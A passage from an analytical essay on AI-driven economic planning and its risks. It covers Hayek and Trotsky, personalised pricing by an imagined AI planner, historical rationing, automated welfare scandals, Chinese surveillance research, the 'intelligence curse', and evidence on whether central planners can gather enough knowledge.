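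Most people know Trotsky's line in a slightly different form. *The Evil of Leon Trotsky Revisited*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, credits Hayek with making it famous, and the condensed version of *The Road to Serfdom* has "opposition means death by slow starvation". Trotsky was describing an instruction to deny work to particular people, whereas in Hayek's wording opponents starve wherever the state is the only employer.

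Trotsky also didn't blame planning. He thought the Soviet Union would fall back by decades without a planned economy. He wanted to keep the plan but change who controlled the planner, by restoring free elections, rival Soviet parties and trade unions. That would help a majority that the planner mistreated, but a small minority might still depend on a planner whom most voters liked.

### Hayek on "merely" economic control

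In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) replied to planners who promised that their power would be limited to the economy. One of them, the American writer Stuart Chase, thought political democracy could survive if it kept out of economic matters.

Hayek answered that nobody except a miser has purely economic goals, because people want money for the sake of other things. A family that loses a tenth of its income can stop eating out and keep paying for piano lessons. The loss seems minor because the family can give up whatever matters least to it. If a planner hands out meals and lessons directly, the planner decides what matters least and may cut the lessons. For this reason Hayek called money "one of the greatest instruments of freedom". A worker rewarded with a better flat instead of higher pay cannot choose what form the reward takes.

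Hayek thought the planner would have nearly as much power if people could spend their incomes freely, because it would still control what was for sale. He gave several examples of how economic powers reach into other parts of life:

- An authority that controls the supply of paper can decide which newspapers appear.
- An office that approves every purchase of foreign currency can decide who travels abroad and which foreign books people read.
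- Governments in Central Europe had harmed national minorities by regulating the industries in which those minorities worked. They did this without breaking the letter of the laws that protected minorities.

He worried even more about jobs. A planner has to control who enters each trade, or what each trade pays, and low pay can keep people out as effectively as a ban.

If machines did all the work, nobody would need protection from a planner that assigned jobs. But people could no longer earn a living from another employer or threaten to strike, so the rest of Hayek's argument would matter more than it did in 1944.

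The weak point in his argument is the move from what a planner could do to what it would do. He was certain that a planner would help some goals and obstruct others, but that is true of any allocator, since a budget that pays for more opera has less left for football. Making opera expensive for everyone is very different from making it expensive only for the government's critics, which is much harder for a planner that pays everyone the same income and charges everyone the same published prices.

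In the condensed version, Hayek accepts that private owners can use economic power to coerce people, but says this is never control over a person's whole life. Company towns came close, because the same firm controlled the jobs, the houses and the only shop, but a family could move away. If one owner held most of the world's machines, moving away wouldn't help, and Hayek's argument against the planner would apply to that owner too.

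### A price for each person

An AI planner could calculate a separate price for every customer as easily as it could charge everyone the same. Parson sees real benefits in this, since Max, his imaginary AI planner, could reduce inequality a little with every sale by charging poor buyers less and paying poor sellers more. But people would lose the anonymity of ordinary shopping, and he suspects they would have hardly any more privacy from Max than from an all-knowing god.

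Parson describes how a reasonable policy might lead to tyranny. Some managers make their workers miserable, and Max could tax this harm as it would tax pollution. But people also harm one another outside work, so a well-meaning planner may want Max to tax grumpy people, people with secret vices, or followers of an unpopular religion. Markets already penalise people for irrelevant things, as Parson admits, but Max could reduce such treatment or increase it without limit. By setting the price of people's labour and the terms of everything they buy, Max could exercise what he calls "unassailable, individualized tyranny".

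Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 a month and buy the same things. After Ana signs a petition, Max adds 25 per cent to every price she sees, but not to Ben's. Her 100 now buys only what 80 bought, though no shop has turned her away or court fined her. If Max constantly changes everyone's prices for good reasons, such as pollution or a shortage of lettuce, she may never find out that part of her bill is a punishment. She could find out easily if shops had to show everyone the same price, and she could avoid the surcharge if Max didn't control every shop.

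Parson considers capture the biggest risk in choosing Max's goals. Anyone who could tilt those goals even slightly would have unprecedented power, and Max's apparent neutrality might hide what they had done. He would therefore let voters or their representatives set only a few general numbers, such as how strongly to favour the worst-off and how much weight to give the future. None of these numbers could single out Ana, but somebody could tamper with any of the many steps between them and her grocery bill. Parson would also want explanations, independent review and compensation for errors.

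On the other hand, he points out that if everyone had an acceptable income without working, losing a job would no longer be a catastrophe, and bosses would have much less power over their workers. But people would then depend on whoever paid that income.

### Rationing under Stalin and in wartime Britain

Max is imaginary, but governments have controlled food, housing and benefits in ways that test parts of the argument.

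| Case | What the authority controlled | Who decided | How people could appeal | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet ration cards and residence permits, early 1930s | Food, housing and the right to live in major cities | Party leaders, factory managers and police | Petitions to officials, but no independent court | About 40 million on bread rations, and millions more without them |
| British rationing, 1940–1954 | Many foods, clothing and fuel | Ministers who answered to Parliament | Local food committees, members of Parliament and, from 1945, elections | Almost the whole population |
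| Australia's Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Repayment of welfare benefits | A government department, using automated calculations | Internal review and a tribunal | About 433,000 |
| Dutch childcare benefits scandal, mainly 2005–2019 | Childcare benefits and their repayment | The tax authority, partly using a risk-scoring algorithm | Courts, which mostly backed the tax authority until 2019 | More than 40,000 parents |
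| China's debtor blacklists and local scores, since the 2010s | Flights, fast trains, loans and some local benefits | Courts, government agencies and cities | Requests for correction, but no courts independent of the Party | Millions of blocked ticket purchases |

The historian Elena Osokina describes Soviet rationing as a hierarchy built around industry. The cities and factories at the top had about 40 per cent of the people on rations but received 70 to 80 per cent of the supplies. Former traders, priests and others stripped of the vote by the state got no ration cards. Most peasants lived on whatever remained after the state took grain from them.

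In November 1932, the Soviet government ordered factories to dismiss anyone who missed a single day's work without good reason, and to take away their ration card and factory housing. The next month it gave factory managers control over the cards and introduced internal passports. People needed a passport and a police registration to live in Moscow, Leningrad and other important cities. The police refused passports to hundreds of thousands of people, who then had to leave. Most peasants did not get passports until the 1970s.

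The worst use of these powers came during the famine of 1932–33, which killed millions. In January 1933, Stalin ordered the police to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine and the Kuban region to look for food. Within about two months they had caught roughly 220,000 people and sent most of them back.

Even this state wasn't the only supplier. Peasants could sell some food at legal markets, a black market thrived, and special shops sold bread for gold and silver. These sources kept many people alive, but they were of little use to a family with nothing to sell.

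Britain also rationed food, from January 1940 until July 1954, with very different results. Adults got the same butter ration whatever their politics, and extra allowances went to whole groups, such as young children and expectant mothers. People chose which grocer to register with, paid in ordinary money and could spend what was left on unrationed goods. Local committees of residents and shopkeepers oversaw the system, and members of Parliament could question ministers about it.

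Wartime Britain provides a test of Hayek's warning about paper, because the government restricted newsprint. Newspapers shrank to a few pages but kept criticising ministers, and newspaper owners ran the company that shared out the paper. The government did silence the communist Daily Worker from January 1941 until 1942, but it used an open ban, which opponents could attack in Parliament, rather than quietly cutting the paper supply.

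British rationing shows that a state can ration necessities for 14 years without becoming a tyranny. It is weaker evidence against Hayek's main claim, which was about an authority that directed the whole economy, because Britain kept private shops and employers. Hayek also accepted that sweeping powers might be inevitable in wartime, and objected to making them permanent. Britain postponed general elections until 1945. After that, voters could remove the people who controlled their rations, and in 1951 they elected a Conservative government that had promised to relax the controls.

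Britain and the Soviet Union both rationed food, so rationing alone can't explain the difference between them. Britain had equal rules, private employers and a legal opposition, all of which the Soviet Union lacked. Two countries are too few to show which of the three mattered most.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

An elected government can also do serious harm to people who depend on it without meaning to punish anyone for their opinions. In Australia, people on benefits report their income every fortnight. From 2015, the government began comparing these reports with yearly income figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain why, the system divided the yearly income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

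Suppose a woman earns 2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. The system averages her yearly income of 26,000 to 1,000 a fortnight, applies that figure even to the fortnights when she earned nothing, and treats her benefits as an overpayment. To prove otherwise, she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

Robodebt, as Australians came to call the system, was powerful because of its scale, not because it used advanced AI. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 cases a year, and at its peak the automated system sent about that many letters a week. In 2021, a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

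People could appeal, but appeals did little to stop the scheme. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department didn't challenge his rulings in a higher court, where a loss would have been public and binding, and it kept averaging other people's incomes. It stopped only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

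The Dutch scandal lasted longer. The tax authority paid parents part of the cost of childcare in advance. If it found a mistake, such as a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, it often demanded back the whole year's money, which could be tens of thousands of euros. It also labelled many of these parents fraudsters and refused them payment plans. From 2013, an algorithm helped choose which applications staff should examine, and for several years it treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk.

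Parents could go to court, but the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Journalists and a few members of Parliament kept investigating, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

In both countries the people who depended most on the state had the least money to fight it. Automation made the Australian mistake much bigger, and in the Netherlands it helped direct suspicion at foreigners, but people wrote the rules and defended them for years. Independent courts, journalists and politicians eventually stopped both schemes. Most of the victims, like Alaskans whose dividend shrinks, also had some other income, which many people would lack in an economy without wages.

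### What China's social credit system does

China has no national score that falls when citizens misbehave and determines what they may buy, though many people outside the country believe it does. Steimer's *Chinas Überwachungsstaat* describes a collection of systems at different levels, only some of which are connected. When she and her colleagues at the German broadcaster ZDF stopped 22 people on the street in Beijing, 20 had no idea what the social credit system was. The sample is tiny and comes from one city, but the result would be strange if a score governed their daily lives.

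The blacklists are the harshest part. A court can blacklist people who fail to pay their debts, and the consequences can also affect their families. People are supposed to come off the list once they pay, but many get stuck on it. Soha's *Được khen trên bảng LED hay bị cấm lên tàu cao tốc* reports that by the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked 17.5 million purchases of plane tickets and 5.5 million of high-speed train tickets. These figures count purchases, so one person may be counted many times.

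Soha, a Vietnamese news site, also reports the case of Li Xiaolin, a lawyer who had to apologise in a defamation case. The court found his letter insincere because he had dated it 1 April. He was blacklisted and could no longer buy plane tickets or get a credit card, though he still supports the system. His case shows the fourth step of the argument on a small scale, since flights and credit cards have nothing to do with defamation. But a blacklist is far from total control, as Li kept his home and could still buy food.

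Some Chinese cities give residents points. The Russian article *Учёные предупредили, что ИИ может превратить социальный рейтинг Китая в систему слежки* (2026) summarises a 2025 Stanford study of one city's scheme. Adults started with 1,000 points and could gain or lose them under 389 rules. Those in the lowest category could come under police surveillance. People in the countryside had fewer chances to earn points than people in town.

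The scheme also considered whether residents had petitioned the authorities. If complaining can lower someone's score, people have a reason not to complain, and the officials running the scheme are less likely to hear about their mistakes. British shoppers did not face this risk when they wrote to their member of Parliament about the butter ration.

Lin Jianxing, a doctoral student in law at Sichuan University, has warned that AI could make such schemes much more intrusive. UA.News' *Chinese scholar warns AI could turn social rating into surveillance* relays a South China Morning Post report on his 2026 article, which came out of a state-funded project. He worries that officials could use AI to predict what people will do, and then treat them worse in health care, lending or public services because of the prediction. People who had broken no law might face restrictions without learning why.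 Anhui province already has a platform that monitors low-income residents for social assistance and shares their data between agencies. Lin's article gives no evidence that China plans a national score run by AI.

The Chinese government also has older ways to make life hard for its critics. In 2023, the Guardian reported that pressure on landlords and hotels had forced the human rights lawyer Wang Quanzhang to leave 13 homes in two months. Beijing has thousands of landlords, but the authorities could put pressure on each one as soon as they knew where he was living. Having many landlords therefore didn't protect him, contrary to the simplest version of the argument.

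### Facial recognition and protest

Steimer thinks China now controls people mainly through cameras, phone tracking, facial recognition and AI, and hardly at all through social credit. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether such technology reduces unrest. Dizikes (2023) explains in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* that they compared 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. They picked out about 28,000 contracts in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

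Local governments bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread in the data), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. The estimate was 0.35 to 0.38 when based only on the variation in unrest that the weather could explain.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because places with more protest buy more cameras, and a simple comparison could make cameras look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually makes unrest more likely and tested whether it had less effect in places that already had more facial recognition.

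| What security agencies had already bought (one standard deviation more) | How far it weakened the effect of the weather on unrest |
|---|---|
| Facial-recognition AI | By about a quarter |
| Facial-recognition AI together with high-resolution cameras | By about half |
| High-resolution cameras without the AI | No clear effect |

When hospitals, schools and other non-security bodies bought AI, it made no difference either. This makes it less likely that the real cause was better-run governments in some places.

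The result for facial recognition alone is rather uncertain, because its margin of error stretches almost to zero in the basic analysis. The result for AI and cameras together is stronger. The researchers counted unrest from news reports, which censors can suppress, but they got similar results for protests, public demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. They don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Their data end in 2020, before governments could have used today's language models to read and summarise millions of private messages.

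Surveillance could make it harder to escape an authority that allocates food and housing. Soviet citizens survived partly by trading on the black market, and a state that could recognise every face and track every phone could stop this trade more easily. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought surveillance technology, and that desk jobs made up a larger share of the hiring. If a government needs fewer police, there are fewer people who might refuse its orders.

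Democracies use the technology too. In 2025, the British Home Office announced ten more vans with live facial recognition. But people there can go to independent courts to challenge how the police use it, and newspapers can report what happens, so the cameras give the government less power over its critics than they would without those checks.

### Rulers who no longer need workers

Stalin could starve his opponents but not everyone, because he needed workers and soldiers. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that advanced AI could remove this limit. They think governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because people can threaten a ruler's hold on power, through votes or revolt. If machines do all the work, the first reason disappears.

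Suppose a government spends 100 on a child's education. The child later earns an extra 500 and pays 30 per cent of it in tax, so the government gets back 150. If nobody earns wages, the government gets back nothing. Parents may still want a human teacher, but a ruler who cares only about money has no reason to pay for one, or for many other services that keep workers healthy and productive.

Drago and Laine compare this future with states that live on oil or minerals. These states often grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, which economists call the resource curse. Company taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether rich countries' revenues come to resemble those of oil states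 as AI companies grow. They expect the AI version of the curse to be worse, because oil runs out and still takes some people to extract.

Their own examples show that the curse is far from automatic. They quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014.

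| | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers face. Rulers who fear a revolt build clinics and schools to keep people content, as Oman's did, while rulers who feel safe keep the money for themselves and their friends. Neither government needed its people's taxes, so fear of revolt can be enough to make rulers look after people.

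Drago and Laine doubt that it will be enough under advanced AI. A government with much better surveillance could spot a revolt before it started, and armed drones could defeat one that did start. A ruler who had used welfare to keep the peace could later return to repression. The findings from China partly support the point about surveillance, but weakening the link between weather and protest by a quarter or a half is far from making revolt impossible.

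Voting may be a better protection. Retired people pay less in tax than they did while working, but rich democracies still spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because pensioners vote. In Norway, voters also control a huge income that doesn't come from their work. The country's oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. But Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials and a critical press for decades before it found oil. Research that Drago and Laine cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

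If AI follows the same pattern, countries would need strong democratic institutions before most of their revenue came from machines. Once it did, a government that wanted to stop holding elections would no longer have to worry about strikes or unpaid taxes, and would have less reason to fear that soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd.

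## Whether one planner could know enough

A planner can have great power over people without running the economy well, as the Soviet state did. How much people would lose by giving up markets depends on whether one planner could learn enough to replace millions of buyers and sellers. Hayek's knowledge problem and Cottrell and Cockshott's calculations are mostly theory. But states, electricity grid operators and large companies have all tried some kind of planning, and neither side can easily explain all the results.

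### How Soviet managers hid what they could make

Soviet planners gave each enterprise an output target. A manager who met it got a bonus of 40 to 60 per cent of a month's salary, according to the encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect*. Suppose a shoe factory has a target of 100,000 pairs and could make 120,000. If it makes 120,000, the planners will probably set next year's target near that level, and a late delivery of leather could then cost the manager the bonus. The manager is safer making 102,000 and claiming that the factory can't do much better.

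When planners base targets on past results, the targets go up easily and rarely come down. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes basing targets on past results as an almost universal feature of economic planning. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) distinguishes two ways managers responded. They understated what they could produce to get a low target, and they held back output to keep it low. A target that was far too high could even tempt them to fail badly so that the next one would be easier.

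A faster computer would still have used the same false figures. The planners also could not simply drop the targets and pay for each pair of shoes because, as Weitzman points out, factories that depend on one another need to know in advance who will produce what. Too little leather stops the shoe factory, and leather that arrives unexpectedly is almost worthless.

In 1971 the Soviet government introduced a cleverer bonus. The planners suggested a target, but the manager could promise more or less, and the bonus depended on both the promise and the result. Suppose the suggested target is 100 (in thousands of pairs) and meeting it earns a bonus of 100. Each extra unit promised adds 2, each unit made beyond the promise adds 1, and each unit short of the promise takes away 3. A factory that can make 120 then faces these choices:

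| Promise | Output | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 100 + 20 × 1 = 120 |
| 120 | 120 | 100 + 20 × 2 = 140 |
| 130 | 120 | 100 + 30 × 2 − 10 × 3 = 130 |

The manager does best by telling the truth. If output is uncertain, the best promise is one the manager has a (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one-half, probability of meeting. Planners who badly need reliable deliveries can raise the penalty for falling short, which leads managers to promise less and keep their promises more often.

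The scheme works for a single year, but a manager may fear that a good result will bring tougher terms later. The state meant to fix the terms for five years at a time, which would weaken this fear. Weitzman admired the scheme but reserved judgement on how it would work in practice. Some enterprises had trouble understanding it, and the authorities had adjusted earlier bonus schemes to even out payments between enterprises, which defeats the purpose of such schemes.

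Economists have also disagreed about how strong the ratchet was. David Granick claimed in 1980 that statistical evidence showed Soviet planners did not raise targets after good results. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* argues that his Soviet sources show the opposite, and adds East German data showing that planners changed targets partly in response to performance.

Private companies set targets too. *The Ratchet Effect* (2024) uses nine yearly surveys of managers and finds that targets rose after a good year. However, managers who had done well found their next target easier to meet, which is not what the ratchet effect predicts. This pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible. So a planner might get honest reports if managers trusted it to keep its terms, but a planner with no court above it and no rival would find that trust harder to earn.

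### Firms that could count on a rescue

In *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986), the Hungarian economist János Kornai describes a different failure, in which firms can spend more than they earn because somebody else, usually the state, will cover the difference through subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. The more a firm expects to be rescued, the less it responds to prices.

Suppose the price of copper rises, and a factory could save 10 million by switching to aluminium. The manager would give up 3 million of savings to avoid the trouble of switching. If the firm pays its own bills, it switches. But if the manager thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the ministry will cover the extra cost of copper, the firm's expected saving is only 2 million, so it keeps using copper even if the planner has set exactly the right price.

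Lange's managers and the users of Kantorovich's shadow prices would have this problem unless the planner could let them fail. Governments in market economies also rescue firms, as the United States did with banks and carmakers in 2008 and 2009. The temptation to rescue firms is greater when the state owns them all, because it pays for the closure as well as the rescue. Full automation might help a little, since closing a factory that had no workers would put nobody out of a job. But if other factories needed its parts, the planner would still have a reason to keep it open.

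### The network that Glushkov did not get to build

Many Soviet scientists thought the main problem was slow calculation. By 1960, about 3 million officials were trying to keep track of the economy, and one forecast suggested that within 20 years the job would take as many people as the entire workforce. These figures come from *The Soviet web* (Reynolds, 2017), which retells the story of Viktor Glushkov, a computer scientist who proposed a national network in the early 1960s.

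His All-State Automated System would have connected some 20,000 computers at factories and other sites to hundreds of regional centres and, through them, to a central hub in Moscow. Workers and managers would have entered data themselves, and electronic receipts would have replaced cash. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* notes that decisions would still have followed the state plan rather than market prices. Computer models would have made planning faster and predicted where supply and demand would balance.

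Glushkov presented the plan to the Politburo on 1 October 1970. The two leaders whose support he expected, Leonid Brezhnev and Aleksei Kosygin, were absent. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, pushed through a counterproposal that allowed computers at important production sites but did not connect them.

Accounts differ on why the plan failed. Cosmos Institute blames the cost, which it puts at over a trillion dollars in today's money. Reynolds puts the cost at 20 billion roubles over 30 years, but emphasises the ministries, which feared losing their powers and had opposed the network for years. Reynolds follows the historian Benjamin Peters, who writes in *How Not to Network a Nation* that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists". American agencies and universities cooperated on their network, while Soviet institutions competed over theirs.

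Nobody built the system, so its failure is weak evidence about whether computers could have run the Soviet economy. Reynolds doubts that early mainframes could have processed so much data. The ministries' resistance is more useful evidence, because it shows that people who hold information in a planned economy may not want to share it. The network would also have carried false capacity figures to Moscow faster, unless instruments had measured output directly.

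### Cybersyn and the truck owners' strike

Chile did build a system, though a much smaller one. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government hired the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help run the firms it was nationalising. The system, Project Cybersyn, had very little computing power and relied on telex machines, which sent typed messages between factories and the capital, Santiago.

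Beer did not want the centre to decide everything. Each factory would send a few figures a day, such as its output or the number of absent workers. A program would look for unusual changes and warn the factory's own managers. The warning would go to the level above only if they failed to fix the problem in the time allowed.

In October 1972, Chilean truck owners who opposed the government went on strike, and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Eden Medina's history *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) describes how officials used the telex network to learn which roads were blocked and where they could find food, fuel and working trucks. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day. The government kept essential supplies moving into Santiago with about 200 trucks still running. The strike ended in early November, after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet.

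Cybersyn therefore helped the government survive, but mainly as a fast way to send messages. People read the messages and decided where to send the trucks, while the forecasting software played little part. The task was also much simpler than running an economy. Everyone knew the goal for the next few weeks, and many of the people sending the reports wanted the government to succeed, so they had little reason to lie. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could test the software in normal times.

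### How an electricity grid plans every five minutes

Electricity grids are a much better test of planning by computer, because operators have used it for decades. PJM, for example, manages the grid for about 67 million people in all or part of 13 American states and Washington, D.C. The process works roughly like this:

1. The day before, the owner of each power plant offers amounts of electricity for each hour, with a price for each amount. The offer also includes limits, such as how long the plant takes to start.
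2. The operator's computer compares the offers with expected demand and chooses the cheapest set of plants to have ready.
3. On the day itself, about every five minutes, the computer decides how much each plant should generate. Supply has to match demand, and no power line may carry too much, even if a large plant or another line suddenly fails.
4. For each of thousands of places on the grid, the computer works out what it would cost to supply one more megawatt-hour there. This becomes the local price, and it is a shadow price of the kind that Kantorovich calculated.
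5. The operator sends each plant its instructions and later pays it the local price.

Suppose there are two towns, West and East, and a line between them that can carry 120 megawatts.

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| Demand in megawatts | 100 | 200 |
| Plant's offer | Up to 400 megawatts at $20 | Up to 200 megawatts at $60 |
| Output the computer chooses | 220 | 80 |
| Local price per megawatt-hour | $20 | $60 |

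If the line had no limit, West's plant would supply everyone at $20. Because the line is limited, West sends as much power as it can carry and East's plant supplies the rest. East's plant would have to supply one more megawatt if demand there rose by that amount, so the price in East is $60. One more megawatt of capacity on the line would save $40 an hour, which helps people decide whether to build another line.

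Power grids use real central planning. One computer tells hundreds of privately owned plants what to do, and the power stays on. This challenges the claim that a central computer can never make better decisions than people on the spot. Plant owners trading with each other could not easily take account of every transmission line, because power from one plant spreads over the whole network.

But the computer relies on offers that other people have to work out. A gas plant's owner knows how worn the turbine is and buys fuel at the market price. Households and businesses decide when to use electricity. In most of PJM's area, private investors decide whether to build a new plant, using market prices for turbines, land and loans. Electricity is also unusually easy to plan. Engineers can measure it exactly and know how it flows, and one megawatt-hour is as good as another, whereas pairs of shoes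 differ.

Like Soviet planners, grid operators rely on information from managers who may gain by distorting it. The owner of a small plant gains little by asking for more than the plant's costs, because the plant gets the local price anyway if it runs, and a higher offer may leave it idle. A company with many plants can gain a lot by switching one off to raise the price for the rest. In January 2001, when California was short of electricity, an Enron trader asked the operators of a Las Vegas plant to invent a reason to shut it down. Independent monitors now compare offers with estimated costs, and grid operators can cap an offer if the plant has too little competition. The monitors can estimate those costs largely because fuel has a market price.

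### How Walmart moved decisions to headquarters

Shop goods are harder to plan for than electricity, but decisions about them have also become more centralised. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives an early example, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies in the 1980s. A computer system at headquarters sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples, based on forecasts of how many customers would come. Debbi Fields, the co-founder, said that the store manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

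Walmart did this on a much larger scale. From 1987, a private satellite network connected every store to headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, so staff there could see how each product was selling. In 1991, a system called Retail Link began automatically generating restocking orders for each store and sharing live sales data with suppliers. Specialists at headquarters, each responsible for a type of product, decided which items a store would stock and in what quantities, and negotiated directly with manufacturers.

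Hayek thought a local shopkeeper would know best about surplus stock or half-empty delivery trucks. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that Walmart's sales data can shift this advantage to headquarters. If peppermint ice cream sells out in one town every Friday, headquarters can notice without anyone explaining why.

Like other companies that plan, Walmart still relies on outside markets. Competition among suppliers for its orders helps it find out what a product costs to make, and a drop in sales may be a sign that a rival has something better. A single national retailer would see the same sales figures but couldn't tell as easily whether people liked its bread or just had no other choice.

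### When central control pays

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig modelled when a firm does better with central control. In a company with a head office and N cafés, for example, either the head office could own the cafés or each local manager could own one. Ownership matters because no contract can cover everything, such as the effort a manager puts into learning what the neighbourhood likes. People make more of this effort if they expect to keep more of what it produces.

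The model divides the company's earnings by the Shapley value, which pays each person their average contribution over every order in which the group could have formed. The result depends mainly on three things:

- The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when the head office runs several cafés together. If λ is 1, coordination adds nothing.
- Local autonomy, α, is how much of the value of that effort the manager could get from the café without the head office. It runs from 0 to 1.
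- K is the number of cafés about which the head office can process enough information to coordinate them.

Under central ownership, managers' rewards for effort rise with λ, but only in the K cafés that the head office can handle. Under local ownership, all N managers have something to fall back on if they quarrel with the head office, which is worth more when α is high. If all cafés are alike, central ownership is certain to produce more when

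λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 10 cafés and α at 0.5, the second bracket is 1 + 0.5 × 11/9, or about 1.61. The threshold then depends on how many cafés the head office can handle:

| Cafés the head office can handle (K) | λ above which central ownership surely wins |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 |

If AI lets the head office handle all 10 cafés instead of two, a modest gain from coordination is enough to make central ownership better. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership might still be better when λ is 3 and K is 2, for example because the head office's own effort matters much more than the managers'.

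All of this assumes that the head office can get the managers' knowledge. In a separate result for two cafés, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that if a manager can't pass on their knowledge, the manager should own the café. AI therefore has to both turn local knowledge into data and process more of it. They think AI is already turning this knowledge into data through sensors, transcripts and systems that learn from recordings of skilled workers.

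The model concerns firms, and extending it to a whole economy would require further assumptions. It takes the value of the cafés' output as given, while a planner without markets would first have to find out what coffee was worth. Managers in the model may put in too little effort, but they do not lie about what their cafés can do, and such lying was a large part of the Soviet problem. The model also assumes that λ stays the same however many cafés the head office coordinates, which its authors acknowledge is a strong assumption.

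### Bigger chains

American retail has changed in the direction the model predicts. The four largest firms' share rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter by 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research finding that firms that invested heavily in information technology grew larger, mostly in sales rather than staff. Across the private sector, the top four firms' share of an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

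Better information is only one possible reason. Large chains can also demand lower prices from suppliers, and private equity firms have bought many small businesses. National figures can also exaggerate the loss of choice. When a chain opens its first shop in a town, its national share rises, but people there may have one more place to buy food. According to research that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite, most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 came from chains expanding into new areas. Four big planners competing for customers are also very different from a single planner.

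### What could keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that could work against centralisation. One is that some situations are so rare that a computer has little data about them. Radiologists, for instance, may recognise an unusual disease that an AI system has hardly ever seen. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this human advantage to shrink as AI gets better at learning from a few examples.

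Distance is a more permanent obstacle. A signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to make some decisions itself. Even on Earth, electricity grids use local switches that cut off a damaged line within a fraction of a second, without instructions from the central computer. Local control may also be better in a crisis, when conditions change quickly. But a local machine can follow rules that the centre wrote, so fast reactions don't require independent owners.

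Laws could also keep decision-making decentralized. Governments can block mergers, restrict the pooling of personal data, or require a human doctor or judge. People may also prefer a human in some jobs. These limits could survive even if a central AI would make better decisions, as long as the people who want them still have a say.

A deeper objection, from Cosmos Institute's reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, is that an AI trained on records inherits the judgement of whoever decided what to record, along with any mistakes. Suppose a bank trains an AI on past meetings with borrowers. The records might include what everyone said and whether the borrower repaid, but leave out the handshake. Collecting more data would reduce the problem, since a camera could record the handshake too. The institute accepts that a system might then learn what to look for by itself, but doubts that it could match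 a banker whose own reputation is at stake. A bank could test this by having both judge similar applications and comparing how many of each one's loans go bad.

The institute also argues that a plan would change the economy it was meant to model, because people behave differently once the plan is in force. This is a serious problem for a planner that uses old data, but less so for one that keeps watching and adjusting, as grid operators do. A reader suggests in a comment below the essay that it holds planning to too high a standard. Perfect planning may be impossible, but a state with sensors and language models could plan far more than states do now, and could do a lot of damage in the process.

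### AI that sets taxes or runs a shop

Researchers have tested AI planners on small simulated economies. The best-known early example is *The AI Economist*, a project at the software company Salesforce that began in 2020. Workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money, while an AI planner set their income taxes. Both the workers and the planner learned by trial and error. On a score that multiplied equality by productivity, the AI's taxes did 16 per cent better than a well-known formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez, even though the workers learned to avoid some tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

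In 2025, Karten and colleagues tried something similar with language models in *LLM Economist*. One model, the planner, set tax rates, and up to 100 others played workers with incomes and backgrounds based on American census data. The planner again produced higher total welfare than Saez's formula. In the "Democratic AI" experiment, other researchers trained a system to share out money in a game with real people.

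These results show that an AI can adjust to people who respond to its rules, at least in simulation. But in both tax experiments the researchers chose how to measure welfare, and the planner could practise on the same economy many times. A real planner would have to find out what people value, and any bad tax it tried while learning would hurt them.

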